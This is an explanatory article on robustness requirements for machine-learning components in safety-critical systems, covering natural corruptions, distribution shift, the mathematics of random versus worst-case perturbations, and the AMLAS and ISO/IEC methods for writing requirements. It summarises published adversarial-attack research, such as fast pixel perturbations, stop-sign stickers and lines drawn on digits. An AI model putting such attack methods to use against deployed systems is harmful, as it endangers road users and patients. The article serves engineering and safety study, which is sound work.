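# Robustness requirements for machine-learning components in cars, aircraft, medical devices and banks: random and adversarial inputs

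## What is input robustness, and why does safety depend on it?

Input robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning component keeps giving acceptable outputs when its inputs are noisy, degraded or deliberately altered. A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by an engineer. A car's pedestrian detector is one, as is a model that scores card payments for fraud. To build one, developers usually collect examples labelled with the right answer and let an algorithm adjust the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until it makes few errors on those examples. They then count its errors on examples they held back. A good score on this clean test set is evidence that the component works on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence that it works on different ones, such as images from a camera with rain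 on its lens.

Input robustness matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science and engineering, defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. On this definition, a system can be safe without being perfect, as long as its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. People accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

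### From a wrong output to a harm

A wrong output causes harm only when something downstream acts on it and every other safeguard misses the mistake. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with the scene, but the National Academies report that the perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

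Suppose a camera-based landing aid estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line, and low sun on wet concrete throws the estimate off by ten metres. The autopilot steers to correct an offset that doesn't exist, and the wheels touch down near the runway's edge unless a pilot or a second instrument catches the error. In hospitals, the National Academies list inexperienced operators and uncooperative patients among the causes of noisy ultrasound images. If the noise makes the software miss a tumour, and a doctor who has come to rely on the software looks only briefly at the image, treatment could start months late. In a bank, a thief can adjust the size and timing of payments until the fraud model's score drops below the bank's limit and the bank releases the money. That harm is financial, so calling it a "safety" problem is a slight stretch, but it also comes from acting on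 a model's wrong output.

Engineers can break these chains elsewhere, for instance by adding radar to a camera or a second human reader to a scan, but they still need to know how often the learned part fails and on which inputs. The National Academies call a 5 per cent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Engineering standards for critical software aim at failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure is per photograph, the second is normally per hour of operation, and a car's camera records the same pedestrian many times. Even so, no plausible conversion closes the gap, and the 5 per cent comes from photographs that nobody has blurred or altered to fool the model.

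### Five terms and one camera

A camera behind a car's windscreen might capture a frame of a man crossing near a bus stop on a dry afternoon. The detector draws a box around him labelled "pedestrian".

A **perturbation** is any change to that frame, accidental or deliberate, from one brighter pixel to a splash of mud over half the picture.

A **natural corruption** is a perturbation that arises in ordinary use, such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise at dusk or, in a bank, a missing field in a loan application. Natural corruptions occur with some frequency, so a manufacturer can estimate how many hours of fog its cars will drive through in a year and weigh the detector's failures in fog accordingly.

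An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. An attacker with access to the image data could change the pixels of our frame too slightly for a passenger to notice. An attacker without that access has to alter the physical scene. The National Academies describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers put carefully designed stickers on stop signs, and a model classified the signs as speed limits. Because an attacker looks for inputs that make the detector fail, the rarity of such images in normal traffic is no measure of the danger.

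**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It affects the whole stream of frames. Suppose the developers collected their training images in southern Spain and the company now sells the car in Finland. The low winter sun, snowbanks and heavy coats are all new, but no single frame is a damaged version of a clean original. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) give a similar example in *Machine Learning Robustness*, with traffic-sign images from a place where it rarely snows and then the same signs in a snowstorm. Hospitals face the same problem when they buy equipment, because models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. Some researchers also use "distribution shift" to cover attacks, but the narrower sense is more useful for writing requirements because the remedy (better data, or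 a limit on where the car may drive) differs from the remedy for tampering.

The **operational design domain**, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions under which the component is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. The manufacturer chooses these conditions, and they can't be inferred from the images. Cars at Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which drive themselves without human help within set limits, depend on an ODD. If the ODD excludes snow, the detector need not find a person in a blizzard. But the car then has to recognise that it has left its domain, and the National Academies warn that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data covers a new input well. Restricting the ODD also doesn't rule out attacks, because an attacker can strike in conditions it includes.

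### How researchers found adversarial examples

Researchers studied deliberate manipulation of a model's input before the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) cites work on it from 2004. The field changed when researchers found how little manipulation was enough to cause errors.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested an assumption most people in the field would have shared, that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify any image very close to it. Using an optimisation procedure, they reliably found exceptions, which they named adversarial examples. Some of the altered photographs were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training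 data, which made it hard to attribute the errors to a flaw in one model. On handwritten digits, ordinary noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while far smaller adversarial changes left none.

Within about a year, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a faster way to make adversarial images. The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the model's error. In the paper's well-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel value, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, the same network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

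The panda is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Goodfellow and his co-authors also measured a failure rate on handwritten digits. They used a larger step of 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1. One type of network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, although people could still read them. The model's confidence therefore did not indicate that its answers were wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the errors to the way many tiny changes add up across a large input, whereas earlier guesses had pointed to the complexity of deep networks.

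Both experiments fed the altered image directly into the network as data. An attacker targeting a car would usually have to get the changes through its camera, whose blur and noise might remove such small changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested this by showing adversarial images to a classifier through a mobile-phone camera, and the classifier still mislabeled a large fraction of them.

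### A formula for small changes

The assumption that failed in 2013 has since become the usual form of a requirement. Write f for the component, x for an input, and d for a way of measuring the distance between two inputs. The component is *locally robust* at x if:

> for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the output f(x′) is acceptable.

ε (epsilon) is the size of the largest change that the requirement covers. Somebody has to choose ε and define "acceptable". For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means the same, correct label; for a landing aid, it could mean a position within three metres of the true one. The label must be correct as well as unchanged, because a detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image never changes its answer but is useless.

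The two most common distances are easy to compute by hand. Imagine a picture of only four pixels, with grey levels between 0 (black) and 255 (white):

| | Pixel values | Largest single change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200, 50 | – | – |
| Change A | 102, 152, 202, 52 | 2 | √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 |
| Change B | 104, 150, 200, 50 | 4 | √(4²) = 4 |

The first distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The second, Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, calculated in the same way as the diagonal of a rectangle. With ε = 3, a requirement that uses the first distance covers change A but not change B, while one that uses Euclidean length covers both or neither.

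On a real image, the two distances can give very different results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Raising every number by one grey level makes a change that nobody will notice, but its Euclidean length is about 388. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 leaves a coloured speck, yet the length of that change is only 255. An ε is therefore meaningless unless the distance is stated, and two suppliers who both claim robustness "at ε = 4" may have tested different things.

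Neither distance suits every input. Moderate fog can change most of the pixels in our frame by dozens of grey levels, so an ε small enough to keep an attack invisible excludes fog. In a loan application, one unit of income and one year of age both count as a change of 1, which makes no sense unless the features are rescaled. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, suggests defining "similar" to fit the task. Similar inputs could be two prompts with the same meaning for a language model, or two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender for an automated decision.

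Hornischer also explains why local robustness can't simply be required at every possible input. In a sequence of frames, fog might thicken gradually until a man in plain view disappears into uniform grey. If each frame lies within ε of the next, and the detector must give the same output for all inputs within ε of any frame, then a detector that outputs "pedestrian" for the first frame must do so for every later frame, including the uniform grey one. Only a detector that gives the same output for every input can meet this requirement. The argument needs an unbroken chain of realistic inputs, so this simple version doesn't apply where gaps wider than ε separate the classes, but road scenes contain many unbroken chains. A workable requirement has to list the inputs at which it applies, let ε vary between them, or require only a high probability of robustness.

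### Robust in what, and against what

A claim that a detector is "robust" is informative only if it specifies two things, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that has to hold, and the second is the set of changes under which it has to hold.

Performance has several measures, and they can move in opposite directions. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real pedestrians. In fog, a detector might keep its recall but triple its false alarms, so that the car brakes for shadows. It is then robust to fog in recall but not in precision, and a buyer told only that it is "robust to fog" would not know about the false braking. The right measure depends on which error is worse. Tamponi and her co-authors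 contrast a shop's theft detector, where staff may accept false alerts to catch most thieves, with a video filter for children, where it is better to block some harmless films than to let a harmful one through.

The second part also depends on the use. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attack, but a researcher forecasting the spread of a virus may not. Ben Braiek and Khomh add a tolerance, the amount of lost performance that the user will accept, which should be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. They also treat good performance on ordinary data as a precondition for robustness. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in sunshine, and the same half in fog, is stable but unfit for use.

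A completed claim, with invented numbers, might read: "When fog reduces visibility to 100 metres, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds within 40 metres falls by no more than two percentage points." A test could show this claim to be false. Robustness to a printed pattern on the pedestrian's jacket would be a separate claim, and the same detector may well fail it.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical document on neural networks, defines a robust system as one that keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances". No real component would meet this definition, and no finite test could show that one did.

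Who specifies the details of a robustness requirement depends on whether it appears in a law, a standard or supervisory guidance. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a company that breaks it can be fined or lose the right to sell its product. Laws tend to be general. For example, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no pass mark. A standard is a technical document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and can specify test methods and numerical requirements. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, although a law may also treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a product meets the law's terms. Supervisory guidance comes from the authority that oversees an industry, such as a banking supervisor, and explains how the authority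 expects firms to meet their duties. It usually lacks the force of law, so a bank may depart from it but should expect its examiners to ask why.

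## How do random and worst-case inputs differ?

Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still recognized about half of the digits it was shown when heavy random noise was added, but misclassified every digit after much smaller changes chosen to fool it. Simple arithmetic explains much of this difference.

### A score with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero, and for one picture the total is 0.5. Every input then changes by 0.01.

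An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score, so 10,000 changes take off 1.0. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer reports a pedestrian.

Random noise moves each input up or down with equal probability. Roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Noise would have to shift the score by fifty standard deviations to make the system miss the pedestrian, which practically never happens. The random and worst-case changes differ only in their pattern of pluses and minuses. They are equally large by both of the usual distances, since in each case no input moves by more than 0.01 and the Euclidean length is 1.

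Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this effect, which grows with the number of input values because an attacker can make more small changes that push the output in the same direction.

Natural disturbances often fall between the two extremes. If 5,500 of the weights are positive and 4,500 are negative, a cloud that darkens every input by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.1, which is ten times the typical effect of noise and a tenth of the attacker's effect. Because the cloud shifts every input in the same direction, the changes cancel less than random noise would.

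### The square root of the number of inputs

In this example, noise has to be about 100 times as large as the attacker's change to have the same typical effect, and 100 is the square root of the number of inputs, 10,000. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that this ratio is proportional to √d for linear classifiers with d inputs, which are models that, like this one, decide by a weighted sum.

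A worst-case change moves an image along the shortest path to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. If the image has a large number of input values, d, a random change is almost at right angles to that path, and only about 1/√d of the movement brings the image closer to the boundary.

A noise test therefore reveals less about the worst case as the number of input values grows. The ratio is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, but only 5 for a loan application with 25 fields on comparable scales.

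Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to neural networks and to attackers with partial control. The random noise needed to make a network label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke" was plainly visible. A much less perceptible change was enough when they searched for the most damaging combination of just ten random patterns. An attacker who can combine m random patterns needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the worst case, which is only ten times as long when m is one hundredth of d. Across four networks, the measured lengths averaged within 10 per cent of this formula. An attacker who controls a small part of the input can therefore come far closer to the worst case than random noise does.

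### From an error rate to a distance

A tester who knows how often a linear model fails in noise can calculate how far away the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is itself a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If the model fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, the boundary lies where it cuts off that share of the curve:

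> distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the standard bell curve into a position on the curve. One per cent of the area lies beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so a 1 per cent error rate at σ = 0.1 means the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233 from the input.

The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which for the 224 by 224 picture is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.233, is therefore about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy, even though 99 per cent of those copies cause no error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise typically shifts each value by about 25 grey levels, which anyone would see. A change of length 0.233, spread evenly over all the values, shifts each by about a seventh of a grey level.

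The same formula shows how little a better error rate helps:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.128 | 303 |
| 1 per cent | 0.233 | 167 |
| One in a million | 0.475 | 82 |
| One in a billion | 0.600 | 65 |

Reducing the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion would be a huge achievement, yet the boundary would be less than three times as far away as before.

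Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several image classifiers, using an attack algorithm to look for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the linear prediction. For a picture of a panda, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made one network label it "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. An attack can miss closer errors, so the distances found are upper limits.

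Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier fails on 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.233 of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the clean original could in principle be far from any error, although the experiments suggest that it usually isn't.

### Where the linear picture stops

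Real decision boundaries are curved. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature at a point on the boundary by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, but must be small if the boundary curves sharply. Their proof for random noise requires the radius to be at least 5d times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is more than 750,000 times that distance for our 224 by 224 picture.

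They could not calculate the radius for a real network, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary. The slices looked nearly flat except at junctions, where two boundaries meet and the curvature can be extreme. The proof allows for junctions because it limits the curvature of the boundary between each pair of classes separately. A few flat slices are weak evidence about a surface in 150,528 dimensions. The close match between the formula and the measurements is a better reason to trust the result.

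This account fails if errors occupy a small pocket close to the image, because noise would almost never land there. A tester could then record no failures even though an error lies right next to the image. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports this pattern in practical image networks, which withstood even large random noise but failed under small chosen changes. Ford and colleagues found a different exception in a digit-reading network whose developers had trained it on adversarial examples. The training made the network more resistant to small attacks but no more resistant to noise.

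The gap between random noise and an attack also depends on how the weights are spread across the inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the square-root ratio for a linear model with randomly chosen weights. If a score depended on only one input, coin-toss noise would move it exactly as far as an attack of the same size, because the attack could not combine changes to several inputs.

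Goodfellow's explanation assumes that a network behaves like a single linear function near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more departures from linearity in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This result undermines the explanation more than it undermines the distance formula, which needs only a fairly flat boundary and which Ford and colleagues checked by measuring distances.

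### Does safety need the worst case if nobody attacks?

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) required a driverless regional train's track-detection camera system to be robust to sensor noise, bad light, dust and droplets on the lens, weather and partly hidden track. They left out deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis judged their likelihood "negligibly small" and because they doubted the technical benefit of testing against them.

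Random tests miss rare failures, which is one reason to require the worst case anyway. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, whereas a search aimed at failures might find one. In a large fleet, such rare failures become routine. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and their detectors process ten frames a second, they process 36 billion frames a day, and a one-in-a-billion failure occurs about 36 times a day. Many of those failures would last a single frame and do no harm, but a fleet that size has many chances to produce a harmful one.

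*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues in response that adversarial examples rarely arise by accident. Developers train a model on the assumption that its inputs are independent draws from one distribution. An adversarial example breaks this assumption because somebody has to construct it, so the paper concludes that without an adversary there is nothing to defend against. The example above partly supports this, since the noise was 167 times as large as the distance to the boundary, yet 99 per cent of the noisy copies were still harmless.

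But inputs from roads and railway lines are not independent draws. Low sun shines into every camera on the same road at the same hour, and it changes thousands of pixels together, like the cloud that changed our score ten times as much as noise did. This is a good reason to search for the worst sun angle or fog density within the operating conditions, but a much weaker reason to search every possible combination of pixel changes, because almost none of those combinations will ever occur on the line.

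Even where attackers exist, it may be wrong to assume that they make only tiny changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. A vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the video to evade detection, as much as the audience will tolerate. Distances between pixel values also correspond poorly to what people notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change by this measure. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, also calls many of the threat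 models in this research "narrow and artificial" and names rain, fog and altered scenes as the practical disturbances.

Small-change tests can be defended without claiming that the threat is realistic. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats them as a simple stand-in for the harder aim of good worst-case behaviour in general. But success on the tests hasn't carried over well to that aim. Gilmer and colleagues took the best-defended digit reader of the time, which resisted small changes to every pixel, and altered only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the network got none of them right. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

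Six tries take little effort, which weakens any claim that nobody will bother to attack. An operator that expects no attackers may be thinking of experts with access to the model's weights, but someone with tape and no expertise could carry out this attack. The experiment also shows that a requirement that covers only tiny changes would not have prevented it.

A worst-case limit can also draw effort away from common failures. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples, using small photographs with severely altered contrast. The ordinary network was right 85.7 per cent of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3 per cent. The adversarially trained network also did worse in severe fog. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that developers may decline to use adversarial training where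 it harms average performance. But Ford and colleagues also found that it raised the average score across a standard set of artificial corruptions, and that it helped more with blur than training on noisy images did. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile therefore depends on how much fog and blur the component will meet.

Probabilistic robustness, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is a compromise for cases without an attacker. It requires correct outputs under most perturbations instead of all of them. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticises worst-case accuracy for giving no credit to a defence that removes most, but not all, of the failures around every image. Probabilistic robustness seems the better default for the train, with worst-case searches limited to physical conditions it will meet, such as glare. It offers little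 protection against an attacker, who will look for the few perturbations that still cause failures.

### Why an attack has no failure rate

Safety engineers traditionally deal with random failures. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, defines a failure rate as the expected number of failures over time, and engineers can estimate the rate for dirty lenses by inspecting enough lenses. The estimate is useful because the cause of failure doesn't depend on the design, as with fog, which doesn't become more common when a detector handles it badly.

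Security engineers face attackers who respond to their defenses. Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, that method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples, measure an error rate and retrain the model. If the attacker can study the finished model before choosing a method, each new version of the model changes the inputs it will receive. A failure rate measured on last year's attacks therefore does little to predict next year's rate, especially if the defender has since blocked those attacks.

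Multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds doesn't give a reliable estimate of risk, because neither probability is stable. The probability of an attack depends on the reward, the cost and the chance of getting caught, all of which can change overnight if someone publishes a working method. The probability of success may be tiny while an attacker is still searching for an input that works and close to one afterwards, because the attacker can reuse it. The same input may also work on every vehicle with the same software, so the failures aren't independent, and a fleet can have many of them on the same day.

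Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a model with errors in a larger share of the input space should be easier to attack. He argued that the share is often irrelevant. His fast method for making adversarial images leads to a set of points with zero volume. Random sampling has no chance of hitting that set, but for most undefended models the set contains an error with very high probability.

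An engineer can calculate how common attacks would have to be before a defence was worthwhile. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network does better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Few carmakers would expect an attack in one frame out of fourteen. That figure applies if all errors are equally bad. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08 per cent. Someone still has to judge whether real attacks are likely to exceed the threshold.

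For the train, Schnitzer and colleagues require the safety case to contain a written argument for leaving attacks out. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve that argument. They don't require a security specialist on the team, although the argument depends on a prediction about what attackers will do.

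## How is a robustness requirement written?

A checkable robustness requirement has seven parts. "The detector shall work reliably in bad weather on the road" is too vague to check, because a supplier and a buyer could watch the same test drive and disagree about whether the detector passed. The table shows a checkable version for a pedestrian detector behind a car's windscreen, with invented numbers.

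| Part | Vague version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | "on the road" | Town streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less, in daylight |
| Perturbation set | "in bad weather" | Rain of 0 to 10 mm per hour, with drops covering up to 5 per cent of the lens |
| Property | "work reliably" | The detector reports each pedestrian in or beside the car's path before the car is 45 metres away |
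| Metric | None | Share of pedestrians reported in time, counting each person once |
| Threshold | None | At least 99 per cent, and at most half a percentage point below the share in dry weather |
| Confidence | None | 95 per cent, from recordings that the developers have never used |
| Outside the range | None | In heavier rain or with a dirtier lens, the car slows to 30 km/h and asks the driver to take over |

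The metric counts people instead of frames because a detector could find a man in ninety frames out of a hundred and miss him in the ten that mattered. The confidence level makes the buyer less likely to accept a detector that passed by luck. A detector with a true detection rate of 98 per cent, below the threshold, has a 36 per cent chance of finding all of the first 50 pedestrians.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes the method of Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The method expresses a requirement as the largest tolerable change in a model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. Since a stable detector can still perform poorly, the table also sets a minimum level of performance. When a model narrowly fails, the method allows engineers to weaken the perturbation until the model passes. This is a good way to find out how much rain the detector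 can tolerate. But if the team then copies the smaller range into the requirement, the car will still meet the heavier rain, and the last row of the table has to cover it.

### From a hazard to a number of pixels

The numbers in a requirement should follow from a harm the system could cause. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a six-stage method for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). At each stage, the team collects evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The full process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians.

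One of the AMLAS examples concerns a pedestrian crossing. With the hazard added at the top, it runs as follows:

1. **Hazard:** the car hits someone on the crossing.
2. **Safety requirement on the component:** when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the object detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position.
3. **Requirement on the model's output:** every box that the model draws is at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
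4. **Performance requirements:** the model places a specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position in each frame, and identifies the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
5. **Robustness requirements:** the model performs as required across a defined range of lighting, and identifies a person whatever their pose.

The safety requirement deliberately doesn't mention machine learning, because it describes what the car needs whatever technology the engineers choose. Hawkins and colleagues don't derive the 50 metres, but braking distances make it plausible. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 33 metres, which leaves the detector 1.2 seconds to find the pedestrian. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared,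 it needs about 41 metres, which halves the detector's time to 0.6 seconds. Rain also makes the pedestrian harder to detect with a camera.

The later steps can easily change a requirement's meaning. A model that draws no boxes meets the requirement on box size. The accuracy requirement is meant to catch such a model, but accuracy also counts correct answers on empty scenes. If only one scene in twenty contains a person, a model that always outputs "nobody" is 95 per cent accurate and passes. Recall would be a better metric, because it ignores empty scenes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and point out that errors differ in severity. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70.

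The rest of the system also affects how strict a model's numerical requirements must be. In another AMLAS example, a model can't reach its required 80 per cent accuracy in every frame, so the car takes the majority result from several consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, five frames at 80 per cent each would give the right majority 94 per cent of the time. But a raindrop that hides a man in one frame will probably hide him in the next four, and then voting barely helps. Before a team relaxes a requirement because of a safeguard, it has to check that the same disturbance won't defeat the safeguard too.

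AMLAS also requires teams to monitor the assumptions behind a model while the system is running. If the developers assumed daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time, so the handover has to begin while the light is still within the tested range.

### Four properties a requirement can demand

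"Performs as required" can mean several things. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (August 2023), describes four properties that engineers can state mathematically and try to prove.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. If a network correctly labels a photograph "car", a stability requirement might be that the label stays the same for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Engineers can also ask how far the photograph can be rotated before the label changes. The property has to hold throughout the stated domain, which testing a set of images can't establish.

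**Sensitivity** is how much the output varies when the inputs change. Engineers measure the variation, find out which inputs cause it and compare the result with what they know about the task. Suppose brightening a runway picture by 10 per cent moves a landing aid's estimate of the aircraft's position by four metres. Brightness carries no information about position, so the landing aid is too sensitive to it. But if the aircraft itself moves by four metres, the estimate should move too.

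The 2022 ISO/IEC draft clearly contrasted stability (not responding to noise) with sensitivity (responding to informative change). But according to a note in the published standard, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts the definition above the note and looks like a drafting error.

**Relevance** ranks the inputs by how much each affects the output. A hospital could require that the lung tissue in a chest X-ray affect the output more than the scanner's label in the corner. A model that relies on the label may do well on the hospital's existing images but fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

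**Reachability** concerns whether a system can get into a given set of states in a given environment. For example, could an aircraft that steers by the landing aid reach the runway's edge after touching down within five metres of the centre line, in any crosswind up to 20 knots? The answer depends on the autopilot and the wind as well as the network. Small errors that always point the same way could take the aircraft to the edge, while larger errors that alternate in direction might cancel out.

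Most proofs cover changes to one sample input, because such properties are easier to specify. ISO/IEC notes that properties covering all valid inputs are more practical when each input variable has a meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. An engineer can set sensible limits for the speed of an approaching aircraft, but not for a single pixel in an image.

### How the wording determines the test

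The property and the threshold largely determine what kind of evidence can show that a component meets the requirement. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (March 2021), divides methods for assessing robustness into three families.

Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and compare it with a target, at a stated level of confidence. A requirement such as "at least 99 per cent of pedestrians in rain" needs a statistical test. A third part of the series, on statistical methods, is in draft. Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a property holds throughout a domain, so they are needed for a requirement such as "for every rotation up to 5 degrees". They produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example,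 experienced drivers might judge in a field trial whether a car brakes acceptably in the wet. Because such judgements are subjective, another team might not be able to reproduce the result.

ISO/IEC recommends combining the methods, since each covers only part of robustness. In its workflow, the team sets goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, and then makes a decision. If the component fails, the team may return to an earlier step and change the metrics. That makes sense when the metric was wrong, as accuracy was at the crossing, but a team that can rewrite its metrics after every failure will eventually pass. The people who approved the original threshold should have to approve the new one.

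These two documents describe methods and contain no pass marks for cars or scanners. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), written for an EU-funded project on safety-critical AI, lists 886 published and draft standards and selects only these two for detailed study. The list comes from five international and European committees, so it leaves out national documents such as Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-2, which also deals with AI robustness.

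### How wide should the range be?

A range that is too narrow makes a requirement easy to pass and nearly useless, so the team has to justify its limits.

Some of the ranges in a requirement can come from the physics of the sensor. Awadid and Robert describe test tools that link each disturbance to a cause, such as electrical noise, a vibrating camera or failed pixels, from which an engineer can calculate a range. For example, a camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels covers about 0.031 degrees per pixel. If its bracket shakes at up to 10 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the picture smears by up to 0.1 degrees, or about 3 pixels. At dusk the exposure might last a thirtieth of a second and the smear would reach about 11 pixels, so a requirement that tests blur only up to 3 pixels would be too weak.

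Field data can also supply ranges for a requirement. For a model that predicts how long patients with liver failure will live, Hawkins and colleagues use historic laboratory results to decide which patients the dataset must include. In their example, the dataset must cover bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49 "as a minimum", based on normal ranges. But high bilirubin is a common sign of liver failure, so a range taken from normal results would leave out many of the sickest patients. Historical records are a good basis for a range only if they come from the population the system will serve.

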